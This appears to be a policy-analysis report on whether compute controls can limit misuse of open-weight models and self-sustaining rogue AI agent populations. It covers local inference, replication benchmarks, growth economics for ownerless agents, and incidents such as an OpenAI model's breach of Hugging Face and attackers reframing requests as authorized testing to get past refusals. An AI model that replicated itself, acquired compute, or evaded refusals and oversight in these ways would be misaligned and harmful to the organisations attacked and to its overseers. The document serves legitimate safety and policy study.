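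Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer model in the same series, appeared in August. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it came within one point of GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters. CAISI's assessment implied that GLM-5.2 roughly matched a closed model from December 2025, so this comparison would put the laptop model about eight months behind closed models.

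Qwen 3.8 27B compares less well with other models on a harder version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports a score of 20. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, lists GLM-5.3 at 32 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists that closed model at 57. Newer competitors account for part of the change, but GLM-5.3 came out in the same month as Qwen 3.8 27B and scores 12 points higher. Most of the nine tests in the new version require agents to do long pieces of work, the kind of ability that matters most for autonomous misuse.

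Open-weight models of all sizes trail by about four months more on private tests than on public ones. Epoch AI found a similar difference on a test it built about assembling IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test, compared with four on Epoch's combined index. If the extra lag is similar for small models, the real lag for personal hardware is about a year. Willison's experience with Qwen 3.8 27B supports a similar estimate, as he thought it would have competed with the best closed models a year earlier. The lag is probably longer for factual knowledge and very long tasks.

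A 128 GB laptop may already be able to hold a better model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 180 billion parameters and uses 6 billion per token. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, its weights would take 97 GB. It scores 320 on a broader index, just below GLM-5.3 at 323, though the two may not score as closely on private tests.

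### How much one machine gets done

For a single user, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on a machine's speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The 4-bit copy of Qwen 3.8 27B takes up 17 GB, and the latest 128 GB MacBook Pro reads memory at 614 GB per second, so it can generate at most 36 tokens per second if it reads the whole model once for each token. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) reports 15 to 30 tokens per second on this laptop and on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia workstation. One request for a drawing used 25,499 tokens, seven-eighths of them for reasoning, and took 21 minutes. That is about 20 tokens per second, or 1.7 million per day if the machine runs continuously.

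The table shows how long different jobs would take at that speed. The time for AISI's simulated network attack is again based on one token in 26 being output. Qwen 3.8 27B might well fail at the attack, so the figures reflect only the amount of text to be processed.

| Job | Tokens written | Time at 20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's drawing | 25,499 | 21 minutes |
| Average task in the Intelligence Index | 110,000 | 1.5 hours |
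| One run at AISI's network | 3.8 million | 2.2 days |
| 10,000 runs at AISI's network | 38 billion | 61 years |

Long tasks would take longer than this because output slows by 30% to 50% on these laptops once the context passes about 10,000 tokens. That would stretch the network attack to between three and four and a half days, and reading new files also takes time. Software can recover some of the lost speed. Willison got about 72% more speed on the DGX Spark by using a less compute-intensive mechanism to predict several tokens ahead and the main model to check the predictions.

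Small models also tend to use more tokens to reach the same result. A developer on the blog Pedal Assist Coding found that Qwen 3.8 on a Mac Studio desktop took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet for some work, mainly because it used so many tokens. Turning reasoning off saves time but makes the models less capable. Without reasoning, Qwen 3.8 27B falls from 20 points to 10 on the newer index.

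A personal machine can batch a few agents. According to *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a user's report on a compressed version of the model, one DGX Spark has room for about 2.56 million tokens of context, enough for 20 agents with 128,000 tokens each. But the machine must read each agent's context for every token that agent writes. If context takes about 40 KB per token, ten such agents on the laptop would together write only about three times as much as one, each at a third of the speed.

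Data centers batch far more agents than local machines do and use less power for each. At NVIDIA's published rate, a GB300 chip draws about 16 watts per agent while running DeepSeek V4 Pro. A laptop might draw 100 watts for one agent with a much smaller model. Even so, cost alone doesn't force a single user to rely on a data center. At the hosted price of $3 per million output tokens, the laptop's daily output would cost about $5, and charges for rereading context could add another $13. Someone who kept the laptop busy could recover its price within a year or two.

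A patient user can run models that don't fit in memory. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs a 1.5 TB model slowly on a computer with 25 GB of memory. Most of the weights have to stay in storage until the model uses them. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters per token, or about 22 GB at 4 bits, and a fast drive reads perhaps 7 GB per second. Each token would then take about three seconds, or somewhat less if the software kept frequently used experts in memory. That is fast enough to answer a few questions overnight, but too slow for most agent work.

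### Splitting a model over the internet

People can also pool machines that are too small to hold a model alone. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. One computer can hold the first few layers and send their output to another that holds the next few. The last computer in the chain produces a token and returns it to the first, which starts on the next token.

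In 2022, researchers launched Petals, a network of volunteers' computers. It ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards over ordinary internet connections at about one token per second.

When a model is split across home computers, most of the lost speed comes from network delay. Suppose a group wants to run a trillion-parameter model on RTX 5090s in different homes. The weights take 540 GB, and each card has about 22 GB free for them, so the group needs 25 cards. If each transfer between cards takes 40 milliseconds, the transfers around the chain take one second per token, however fast the cards are. While the model writes, each transfer carries only about 14 KB. But for a new input of 100,000 tokens, each transfer carries 1.4 GB, which takes more than nine minutes to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second.

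Recent systems try to make inference over the internet faster. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents BloomBee, which addresses the number of transfers and the amount of data in each one separately, and compresses the data without changing the model's answers. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on scheduling. Its system first decides which layers to put on which graphics cards, based on each card's memory and connections, then picks a chain of machines for each request based on how busy they are. On real volunteer machines, it responded faster and handled more work than earlier decentralized systems. Those earlier systems were slow, though, and no scheduler can remove the time data takes to travel between homes.

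Putting the machines on one desk removes most of the network delay between them. Willison (2025) reports that the developer Awni Hannun split the layers of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, between two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each and generated 15 tokens per second. A small group that wants one strong agent is therefore much better off with two large machines than with 25 small ones in different places.

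Delay matters less to a group with many agents, because the cards can work on one agent's token while another's is in transit. Kimi K2.6 needs 35 KB of memory for each token of context, so an agent with 128,000 tokens would take up about 180 MB on each of the 25 cards. Each card has 7 GB left for context, enough for nearly 40 such agents. If each agent still wrote one token per second, the chain would produce about 3.4 million tokens a day, roughly twice as much as one laptop running a far smaller model. The cards would cost about $60,000. If any owner switched off a computer, all the agents would be interrupted until another machine took over its layers.

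### How far the boundary has moved

The table compares what a person or small group could run privately in late 2026. The first two speeds are measurements, and the others are estimates based on the figures above.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second for one agent | Time to write 3.8 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 128 GB laptop | Qwen 3.8 27B | 20 | 2.2 days |
| Two 512 GB desktops | Kimi K2 Thinking | 15 | 3 days |
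| Four 512 GB desktops | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | 9 days |
| 25 gaming cards in separate homes | A trillion-parameter model | 1 | 6 weeks |
| One small computer with a fast drive | GLM-5.3 | 0.3 | 4 to 5 months |

Someone who can afford several large desktops and accepts slow work can run a single agent on even the best open-weight models without a data center, so controls on data centers can't reach it. GLM-5.3, the model that produced Epoch AI's Firefox attacks, would fit on one 512 GB machine at 4 bits per weight. Hosted copies generate about 89 tokens per second. At 15 per second, attacks that took 12 to 48 hours would take 3 to 12 days, or longer if the original work ran several agents in parallel. Some attacks would then take longer than the week between browser updates, so keeping such a user out of data centers would still give some protection.

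Larger campaigns are much harder to hide at home. Running the network attack ten thousand times in a month would take about 740 laptops running one agent each, or around 250 running ten agents each. Nine GB300 chips could do the same work with a much larger model. A criminal group could conceivably buy 250 laptops, but renting nine chips is far easier. Running 10,000 agents continuously would take thousands of laptops.

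The number of agents the laptop can run is growing more slowly than their ability. The laptop's memory bandwidth grew by about 20% a year between late 2023 and early 2026, and its memory didn't grow at all. The best local model became almost three times faster in 19 months, mostly because it got smaller, but newer models reason for longer, which uses up part of that gain. Ability improves with new weights, which owners can download to their existing machines in an afternoon. If local models stay one year behind the best closed models, one agent on a laptop will be able to do many of the tasks that only the best closed models of December 2026 can do by around the end of 2027.

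## Could self-sustaining agent populations obtain enough computing power?

Compute controls look most promising against agents that no person directs. A criminal with a good laptop already owns the hardware to run one agent, but agents without an owner have to keep buying or taking all the compute they use. They could probably get some, but whether they could get enough for a large population depends on how much they earn, what compute costs them and how quickly people shut them down.

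Self-sustaining agent populations are still hypothetical. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement, but have not yet fully escaped. Its main example is the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) covered in July.

### The loop such a population needs

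A self-sustaining agent population is a group of running copies of an AI model that keeps itself going without a person supplying money, accounts or hardware. The agents have to earn or take resources, turn them into compute, start new copies to replace those they lose, and survive attempts to shut them down.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays the bills and can stop the agent by cutting off its accounts. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but depends on one host, which can stop it by closing its account, however much money it has. At the third, the agent can start copies on other machines, and at the fourth it can also change its methods when the market or a platform's rules change.

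Developers have already released software for the second level. The cryptocurrency publication Bankless describes Automaton, an open-source agent template from the Conway project. The agent keeps checking its wallet balance and stops if it can't earn enough to keep running, but the template doesn't give it a way to earn money.

Early self-sustaining agent populations may have owners. Qu and colleagues expect the first ones to send some of their income to their developers, because this gives developers a reason to build them. Investigators would then have a person to look for. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can also stop them from growing by withdrawing the money.

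### When growth stops

Qu and colleagues give two conditions for persistence. An agent's expected revenue must at least equal its operating costs, which include inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. New copies must also start faster than people take old ones down. If the agents spend their whole surplus on new copies, the two conditions combine into one growth rate:

daily growth rate = (r − c) ÷ k − d

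Here r is what one agent brings in per day, c is what it costs to run per day, k is the cost of starting one more copy, and d is the fraction of agents that people shut down each day. The population grows only if:

r > c + d × k

If r is less than c, the agents have no surplus to pay for copies. They use up their savings and stop running, even if nobody tries to shut them down.

The table gives a numerical example for agents that run GLM-5.2 around the clock. Each agent costs about $30 a day at the list price AISI used to estimate a cost of $46 for a simulated network attack. The $100 cost of starting another copy is an assumption, and the revenues and survival times are illustrative.

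| Revenue per agent per day | Running cost per day | Average time before shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29 | $30 | Any | Stops when savings run out |
| $35 | $30 | 50 days | Grows 3% a day, doubling in 23 days |
| $35 | $30 | 10 days | Shrinks 5% a day, halving in 14 days |
| $50 | $30 | 10 days | Grows 10% a day, doubling in 7 days |
| $50 | $45 | 10 days | Shrinks 5% a day, halving in 14 days |

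In the last two rows, a 50% rise in the cost of compute turns rapid growth into decline. Shutdowns work less directly, because their effect depends on what it costs to replace a copy. If people shut down a tenth of the agents each day, each agent has to earn an extra $10 a day to cover replacements when a new copy costs $100, but only 10 cents when it costs $1. Anything that makes it harder to open a new account, such as a customer check, raises the replacement cost and makes every shutdown more effective.

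### What agents can earn or take

Qu and colleagues report one of the few published figures for an agent's earnings. The agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. That is just short of the cost of running GLM-5.2 continuously, but far more than the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about 80 cents a day based on AISI's estimate. At that price, even a small income would cover an agent's inference.

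But one good week for one agent is weak evidence of what 10,000 could earn, because they would be competing for the same readers and customers. In another experiment, researchers gave six agents their own budgets and ran them for about twelve weeks. They reported a first payment from outside, but that does not show that the agents could sustain a growing business. Qu and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the evidence. Agents cover their costs on some paid tasks in benchmarks, but these mostly test isolated tasks, whereas a real business has to keep finding work.

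Competition from lawful companies should make it harder over time for self-sustaining agents to obtain enough compute. Anyone can run the same open-weight models to do the same work, and companies will keep entering the market as long as the work pays more than the compute costs. This drives r down toward c. Companies also buy compute in bulk and don't lose their accounts every few weeks, so they can make a profit at prices that would bankrupt the ownerless agents.

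Agents that avoid hosted services must pay for enough chips to hold the whole model. A trillion-parameter model needs at least seven H100s, which at an illustrative $1 per chip per hour cost at least $168 a day, even if they run only one agent. Several agents can share the machine and split the bill, but then a single shutdown stops them all. Buying tokens from a company that hosts the model is much cheaper for a single agent, but that company then controls the agent's account and handles its requests.

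Crime is probably the best source of income for such agents, because lawful companies won't compete for it. If intrusions cost $850 each, as in the earlier example, a modest success rate could pay for a lot of compute. Controls on compute would still apply when the agents tried to buy it.

Agents could also steal compute. Criminals already steal access to cloud accounts, and c would fall almost to zero for an agent that did the same. Growth would then depend mainly on whether the agents got into new machines faster than the owners removed them. Owners of machines that run large models have good reason to watch them, since they could have sold every stolen hour. Owners of old office computers watch them much less closely, but most of those computers can run only small models.

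### The debate since 2024

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French AI safety center CeSIA set off much of the public argument in May 2024 with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024). The post argued that people concerned with AI safety were neglecting agents that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Its economic test is a version of the condition above. If a chip costs $1 an hour and an agent can reliably earn $1 an hour, the number of agents can start to grow exponentially. Segerie expected the number to level off eventually, but thought the agents might by then be as hard to get rid of as an endemic virus.

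Segerie worried most about adaptation. Early agents that could copy themselves but not adapt might be easy to stop. Once agents could adapt fully, however, competition would favor the ones best at surviving and gathering resources, whatever their developers had intended. Segerie put the chance that this would start a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60%, and called for a nonproliferation treaty. The post says a model that could do this would already be on file-sharing networks, where nobody could delete it. That is true of the weights, but the copies would still need chips to run.

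The main critic in the discussion that followed focused on those chips. The critic argued that ownerless agents would operate on the fringes of society while people constantly tried to find them and shut them down. To remain a threat, the agents would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less compute. The critic accepted that people might struggle to stop the agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. A larger population would do more work but would also be easier to detect and shut down.

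A second participant agreed that replication wasn't a compelling threat by itself, but doubted that anyone could close off lawful access to compute. Governments would have to stop people from buying or renting servers with eight H100s, which are common. Someone else said they had rented three such servers a week earlier without any identity check. The second participant worried most about what would happen if governments wanted to slow AI development. Companies might comply while ownerless agents carried on, which could make a serious slowdown attempt perhaps 20% less likely to work. The critic replied that governments able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to cut off most of the agents' compute.

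A third participant defended a narrower claim, that agents with roughly human abilities might be difficult to shut down completely. This person thought the world could keep such agents from getting most of the chip supply and didn't expect them to get even 5% of it. The agents' position would worsen as manufacturers and governments took more care over new chips.

Both sides mostly accepted that ownerless agents would continue to have far less compute than lawful users. They disagreed about whether anyone could remove the last of these agents, and about how much a small surviving population would matter. Controls on compute can do much to keep a population small, but they are poorly suited to removing the last few agents, which need only a server or two.

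The growth of models has also changed the argument over eight-chip servers. One of these servers has 640 GB of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight but not for Kimi K3 or its successor. The participants in 2024 were already considering a model with 5 TB of weights, which would need at least eight such servers working together. One participant estimated that 20 servers with 160 H100s in total could produce about 15,000 tokens per second on a model with roughly ten trillion parameters. That would be enough for about 430 agents at 35 tokens per second each, before allowing for the time they spend reading. A customer with 160 chips is easier to spot than one with eight but, as the earlier capacity estimates showed, still unremarkable.

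The debate resumed in 2026, after models had proved capable of serious attacks. One contributor forecast that ownerless agents would never control more than 1% of the world's inference compute, because defenders would have more compute and better models, unless AI companies neglected their own security or rules kept the best models away from defenders. Critics pointed out that attackers using stolen machines pay nothing for compute, while defenders pay for theirs. A security practitioner estimated that at least two in three companies couldn't hold out for more than a few weeks against a moderately skilled attacker targeting them. This is one person's impression, and the practitioner acknowledged that companies that call in a security expert tend to have security problems.

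### How many chips one copy needs

A calculation from a discussion of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, gives another way to judge how large a population could get. The question was whether a copy of an advanced model called Agent-2 could find anywhere to run if it escaped. The fictional company that built it, OpenBrain, has about 15% of the world's AI compute, and all of that compute together could run about a million copies. Each copy would therefore need:

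0.15 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000015 of the world's compute

This was rounded to one ten-millionth in the discussion. If the world has 15 million H100-equivalents in operation, which is within Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025, the unrounded figure comes to 2.25 H100s per copy and the rounded one to 1.5, or about two.

The figure of two H100s per copy is an average for a company that batches huge numbers of copies on the same chips. Two H100s have only 160 GB of memory, far too little for a trillion-parameter model. An escaped copy would need a machine with enough memory to hold the whole model, and that machine could run several copies. The figure is therefore useful for estimating a population's size from its share of the world's chips, but it underestimates the smallest machine that could run one copy.

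The next table makes that estimate and compares it with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ran 1.4 agents per H200 in Artificial Analysis' tests.

| Share of the world's compute | H100-equivalents | Copies at 2.25 chips each | DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at 1.4 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 6,700 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 150,000 | 67,000 | 210,000 |
| 15% | 2.25 million | 1 million | 3.2 million |

Even a 1% ceiling would allow tens or hundreds of thousands of agents, which could do a great deal of harm through fraud or intrusion with far less compute than a leading company has. In the discussion of *AI 2027*, one participant pointed out that many servers could hold a copy, including some in universities and hobby projects, and that even the least secure 0.1% might be enough to start with. By the table's figures, that share could support thousands of copies, still less than 1% of the number OpenBrain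 could run.

The number of chips per copy depends on the date assumed, because the scenario is set in a future with more chips than the world had in 2025. If there were 60 million H100-equivalents, OpenBrain's 15% would come to 9 million, or nine per copy. The scenario's ratios are also assumptions about an imaginary model, so measurements of real open-weight models are better evidence about the agents anyone could run today. The most capable models may still need several times more compute per copy, as in *AI 2027*.

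### Tests of replication

The most relevant tests break replication into steps and measure each one. AISI's RepliBench has 20 evaluations covering four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute and keeping access to it. The tasks are simplified and include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks needed to use financial services.

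On 11 of these evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. If downloadable models trailed by the four to eight months the institute gives for general ability, they had probably reached the same level by the first half of 2026.

In RepliBench, the models did best at obtaining compute and money. They had more trouble copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them. This casts some doubt on the critic's view that buying compute is the easiest step to stop, but doesn't contradict it. RepliBench measures whether a model can complete a simplified purchase, while the critic was talking about what sellers could do to prevent one. Checks by sellers might stop a model that could otherwise buy compute easily.

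A high average score also doesn't mean that a model can complete the whole sequence. If each of the four stages had a 60% chance of success and the stages were independent, all four would succeed in about 13% of attempts. Each agent would then need about eight attempts to replace itself before being shut down, and the failures would add to the cost of each new copy. The real chance could be higher if agents can retry a single step, or lower if a failed attempt gets them noticed. AISI judged in its report that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence of any spontaneously trying to replicate. Both findings concern models released up to October 2025, so they are poor guides to what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

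Other studies report higher success rates on easier versions of the problem. *The King and the Wizard*, a blog post about whether AI systems seek compute, cites a finding that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, including 14-billion-parameter models running on consumer hardware. A model of that size takes up about 7 GB at 4 bits per weight, so it is easy to find room for another copy. Running a second copy of a trillion-parameter model takes far more memory, and these larger models are the ones that controls on data centers could affect.

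*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents, and both Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 replicated successfully every time. But the two behaved very differently in a realistic setting, so the paper warns against using success rates to measure risk. It proposes measuring the frequency and extent of uncontrolled replication instead. *SOCK*, a benchmark from the same month, also scores models by their level of replication and persistence rather than by a single pass mark.

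*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment that tests whether agents replicate when their instructions don't mention it. The agents manage services on a working cluster of servers, where heavy demand or a shortage of resources gives them a reason to copy themselves. This tests their tendency to replicate more realistically than a direct order would. But the cluster already belongs to the people running the experiment, so it doesn't test whether agents could find and pay for computing power themselves.

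A 2026 experiment came closer to testing theft. Researchers built a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and used small open-weight models from 2025 to direct it. In a test network, the worm reached new machines and started copies of its model on some of them. The security practitioner from the 2026 debate considered the network's weaknesses easy to exploit and their combination unusually bad, though each also occurs in real companies. The experiment is evidence that small models can spread through neglected machines, which controls on data centers wouldn't reach. It provides much less evidence about whether agents could take over and keep the well-guarded servers that large models need.

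The biggest weakness of all these tests is that they are too short. A population's growth depends on what agents earn over weeks or months, what each new copy costs them once failures are counted, and how soon people shut them down. A test that takes a few hours on supplied machines can't measure any of these. Qu and colleagues call for benchmarks that follow agents' finances under realistic market conditions. To be much use for evaluating controls on compute, such a benchmark would also need to include cloud providers that check their customers and close suspicious accounts.

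## What misuse and chip restrictions have shown in practice

By late 2026, AI agents had attacked real organizations, and the United States had spent four years trying to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. The best-documented attacks used so little compute that no plausible cap would have stopped them. The export controls may be starting to slow the training of new Chinese models, but smugglers had probably evaded the controls with hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. None of these events involved a known population of thousands of hostile agents, the situation in which limits on compute should help most.

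### The attack on Taiwan's government

On August 12, 2026, the Israeli cybersecurity company Dream said that AI agents had stolen data from an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the next day that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July, using a mix of manual work and AI agents.

Dream reconstructed the campaign from about 1,400 of the attackers' working files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the attackers used two open-source agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw, and ran up to eight agents at a time in 12 waves over about four days. The agents got into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) adds that the attackers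 then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

It is unclear how independent the agents were. SecureWorld calls the attack fully autonomous, while the ministry described it as a hybrid. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, quote a security researcher who said that a capable person must have chosen the targets and set the goals. Dream declined to share its data with them. The ministry has confirmed the attack and the use of agents, but its statement doesn't cover most of Dream's figures.

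It is also unclear whether the attackers used an open-weight model. Hermes and OpenClaw are the software around a model, and they work with closed models too. SecureWorld mentions open-source models but doesn't name any. It also reports that the models refused some steps until the attackers described the work as authorized testing. That could have happened with a closed model or an unmodified open one, but attackers who had edited the weights to remove refusals wouldn't have needed to give that explanation.

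The published accounts don't establish whose chips ran the model, so it is unclear who could have intervened. A company hosting the model could have read the requests and closed the account. A company renting out a server would have known only that a customer was using it, unless it inspected the customer's activity. If the attackers owned the hardware, no provider could have intervened.

The attack would have been too small to stand out. Eight agents running nonstop for four days would cost about $960, based on the earlier estimate of $30 a day for an agent running GLM-5.2. One eight-chip server could have run them all. A rule that made providers investigate customers with 100 chips, let alone 1,000, would not have covered this attack.

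### Criminal interest in GLM-5.2

Criminals began discussing GLM-5.2 within days of its release in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* cites Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums describe how easily they could get the model to help. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the company Halcyon, said criminals had been buying specially adapted models and stolen access keys from each other. They could now download GLM-5.2 instead and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts.

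This is good evidence of interest, but it is weak evidence of harm because the article doesn't identify a victim, count the users or establish where anyone ran the model. Baker also said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found was poor, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a much larger scale. Baker said this in June, before the more capable Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out.

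Data-center controls would not reach much of the activity Bass described. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per weight it fits on one desktop with 512 GB of memory. A smaller model on a laptop can write phishing emails. A criminal group might still rent chips for speed or to run many agents, which would give its provider a chance to notice.

### Stolen accounts

Criminals can also run models at someone else's expense. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that intruders had used stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models, apparently to sell the access. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. In January 2025, Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group it accused of using customers' stolen keys to reach AI models on its Azure cloud service and reselling the access.

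The $46,000 is an estimate of the most a thief could spend, not an actual bill. At list prices, that amount would pay for about 1,500 agents running GLM-5.2. A stolen account with high spending limits could therefore run many agents until somebody noticed.

A thief who steals access to a hosted model doesn't get the weights or the chips. The provider can cancel the key, and the account's owner will eventually see the bill. Identity checks do little here because the real customer has already passed them. A sudden jump in use is a better warning sign.

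There is much less public evidence of criminals hijacking AI chips to run large open-weight models. Criminals have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, so the basic method is familiar. But the owners of servers big enough to run these models are more likely to notice a hijacking.

### The breach at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions launched from numerous short-lived sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. The agents collected credentials for cloud accounts and server clusters, then moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but it was still working out whether the breach had affected partners' or customers'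 data.

At that point, Hugging Face didn't know whether the agents were using an open-weight model or a hosted one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. The model presumably ran on hardware under OpenAI's control, so OpenAI was best placed to stop it. Checks on people who rent chips to run downloaded models wouldn't have helped, and heavy use wouldn't have looked unusual at a company of OpenAI's size.

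The stolen credentials might have given the agents access to more computing power, but Hugging Face doesn't report that they used any of it to run copies of their model. The breach is therefore evidence that agents can take over parts of a real company's systems, not that they can sustain a growing number of copies there.

According to the disclosure, Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Staff then had to reconstruct what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials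 inside the company.

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate the attack but isn't known to have stopped it. People disagree about how much to conclude from the episode about open weights in general. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

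The facts support a narrower claim than Delangue's. Safeguards on hosted models can fail to distinguish investigators from attackers, and a private copy of a capable model solves that problem. Companies that sell closed models could also solve it by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, though an organization would need to arrange this before an attack.

The investigation probably needed little compute. A reader commenting on the disclosure thought four Nvidia DGX Spark workstations could run GLM-5.2 for this kind of analysis, which is plausible because together they have 512 GB of memory. Controls that exempt small users wouldn't interfere with a defender using this equipment, but they would also miss an attacker using it.

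### Chip shortages at Chinese AI companies

Chinese AI companies already have strong models, so they are a useful test of what a chip shortage does. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts their access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centers, where they had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the companies. It reports that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. It also reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also mentions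 delays at DeepSeek.

One of the sources attributed GLM-5.5's delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, which made it harder to train on answers from American models. The chip rule might delay the model further, into early 2027 or later. Moonshot's longer interval is also a forecast, and it assumes a complete loss of access. The evidence that the new rule slows training is suggestive, but the rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

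If Moonshot's forecast is right, the newest Moonshot model available for download would be six months old on average instead of three. Defenders would have more time before they faced the next one. The lag of open-weight models as a group would grow less if other companies kept releasing on schedule.

A chip shortage can also push companies to use chips more efficiently. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. According to the company, a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true and the weights become public, attackers will need less memory to run a model of that quality. A restriction that slows the training of large models may therefore encourage companies to develop models that are easier to run privately.

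Chinese companies have had trouble serving customers as well as training models. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped letting customers add credit to their accounts for almost three weeks because it was short of server capacity. Z.ai limited sales of its coding subscription in January 2026 and raised the price the next month. These cases support the premise behind controlling inference compute, which is that even a company that owns the weights can't serve everyone without enough chips. They don't show how much export controls contributed, because rapid growth in demand can cause the same shortage.

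A chip shortage at the developer does not limit everyone else's use of a published model. Other organizations with chips can host it, as CAISI did when it tested GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. Export controls can therefore reduce the number of copies of Kimi K3 that Moonshot runs for customers without reducing the number that run worldwide. To limit agents that use the model, governments would need controls on whoever runs them.

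Restricting one group of customers can make chips slightly cheaper for everyone else, including criminals who can hide their identities. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia have been approaching American clients to replace the Chinese companies that can no longer rent their chips. An index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 per chip-hour at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later. The restriction may have caused part of that drop, although falling investment in AI could have too. At the lower price, renting an eight-chip server for four days, the length of the Taiwan campaign, costs about $5,500.

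### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite export controls, smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies used in other countries.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One starts from indictments and news reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. In the largest case, an American indictment accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Epoch AI reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggled chips, but considered anything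 from 10% to 80% plausible. The middle estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, Epoch AI reached a central estimate of about 700,000 chips. The two methods agree fairly well, but neither is precise, because successful smuggling leaves little evidence.

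The table compares the combined estimate with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It also shows how many agents the smuggled chips could run on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.4 agents per H100-equivalent, the rate measured earlier for the H200.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents smuggled | Share of the world's compute | Agents they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5% | 410,000 |
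| Middle | 660,000 | 3.3% | 920,000 |
| High | 1.6 million | 8% | 2.2 million |

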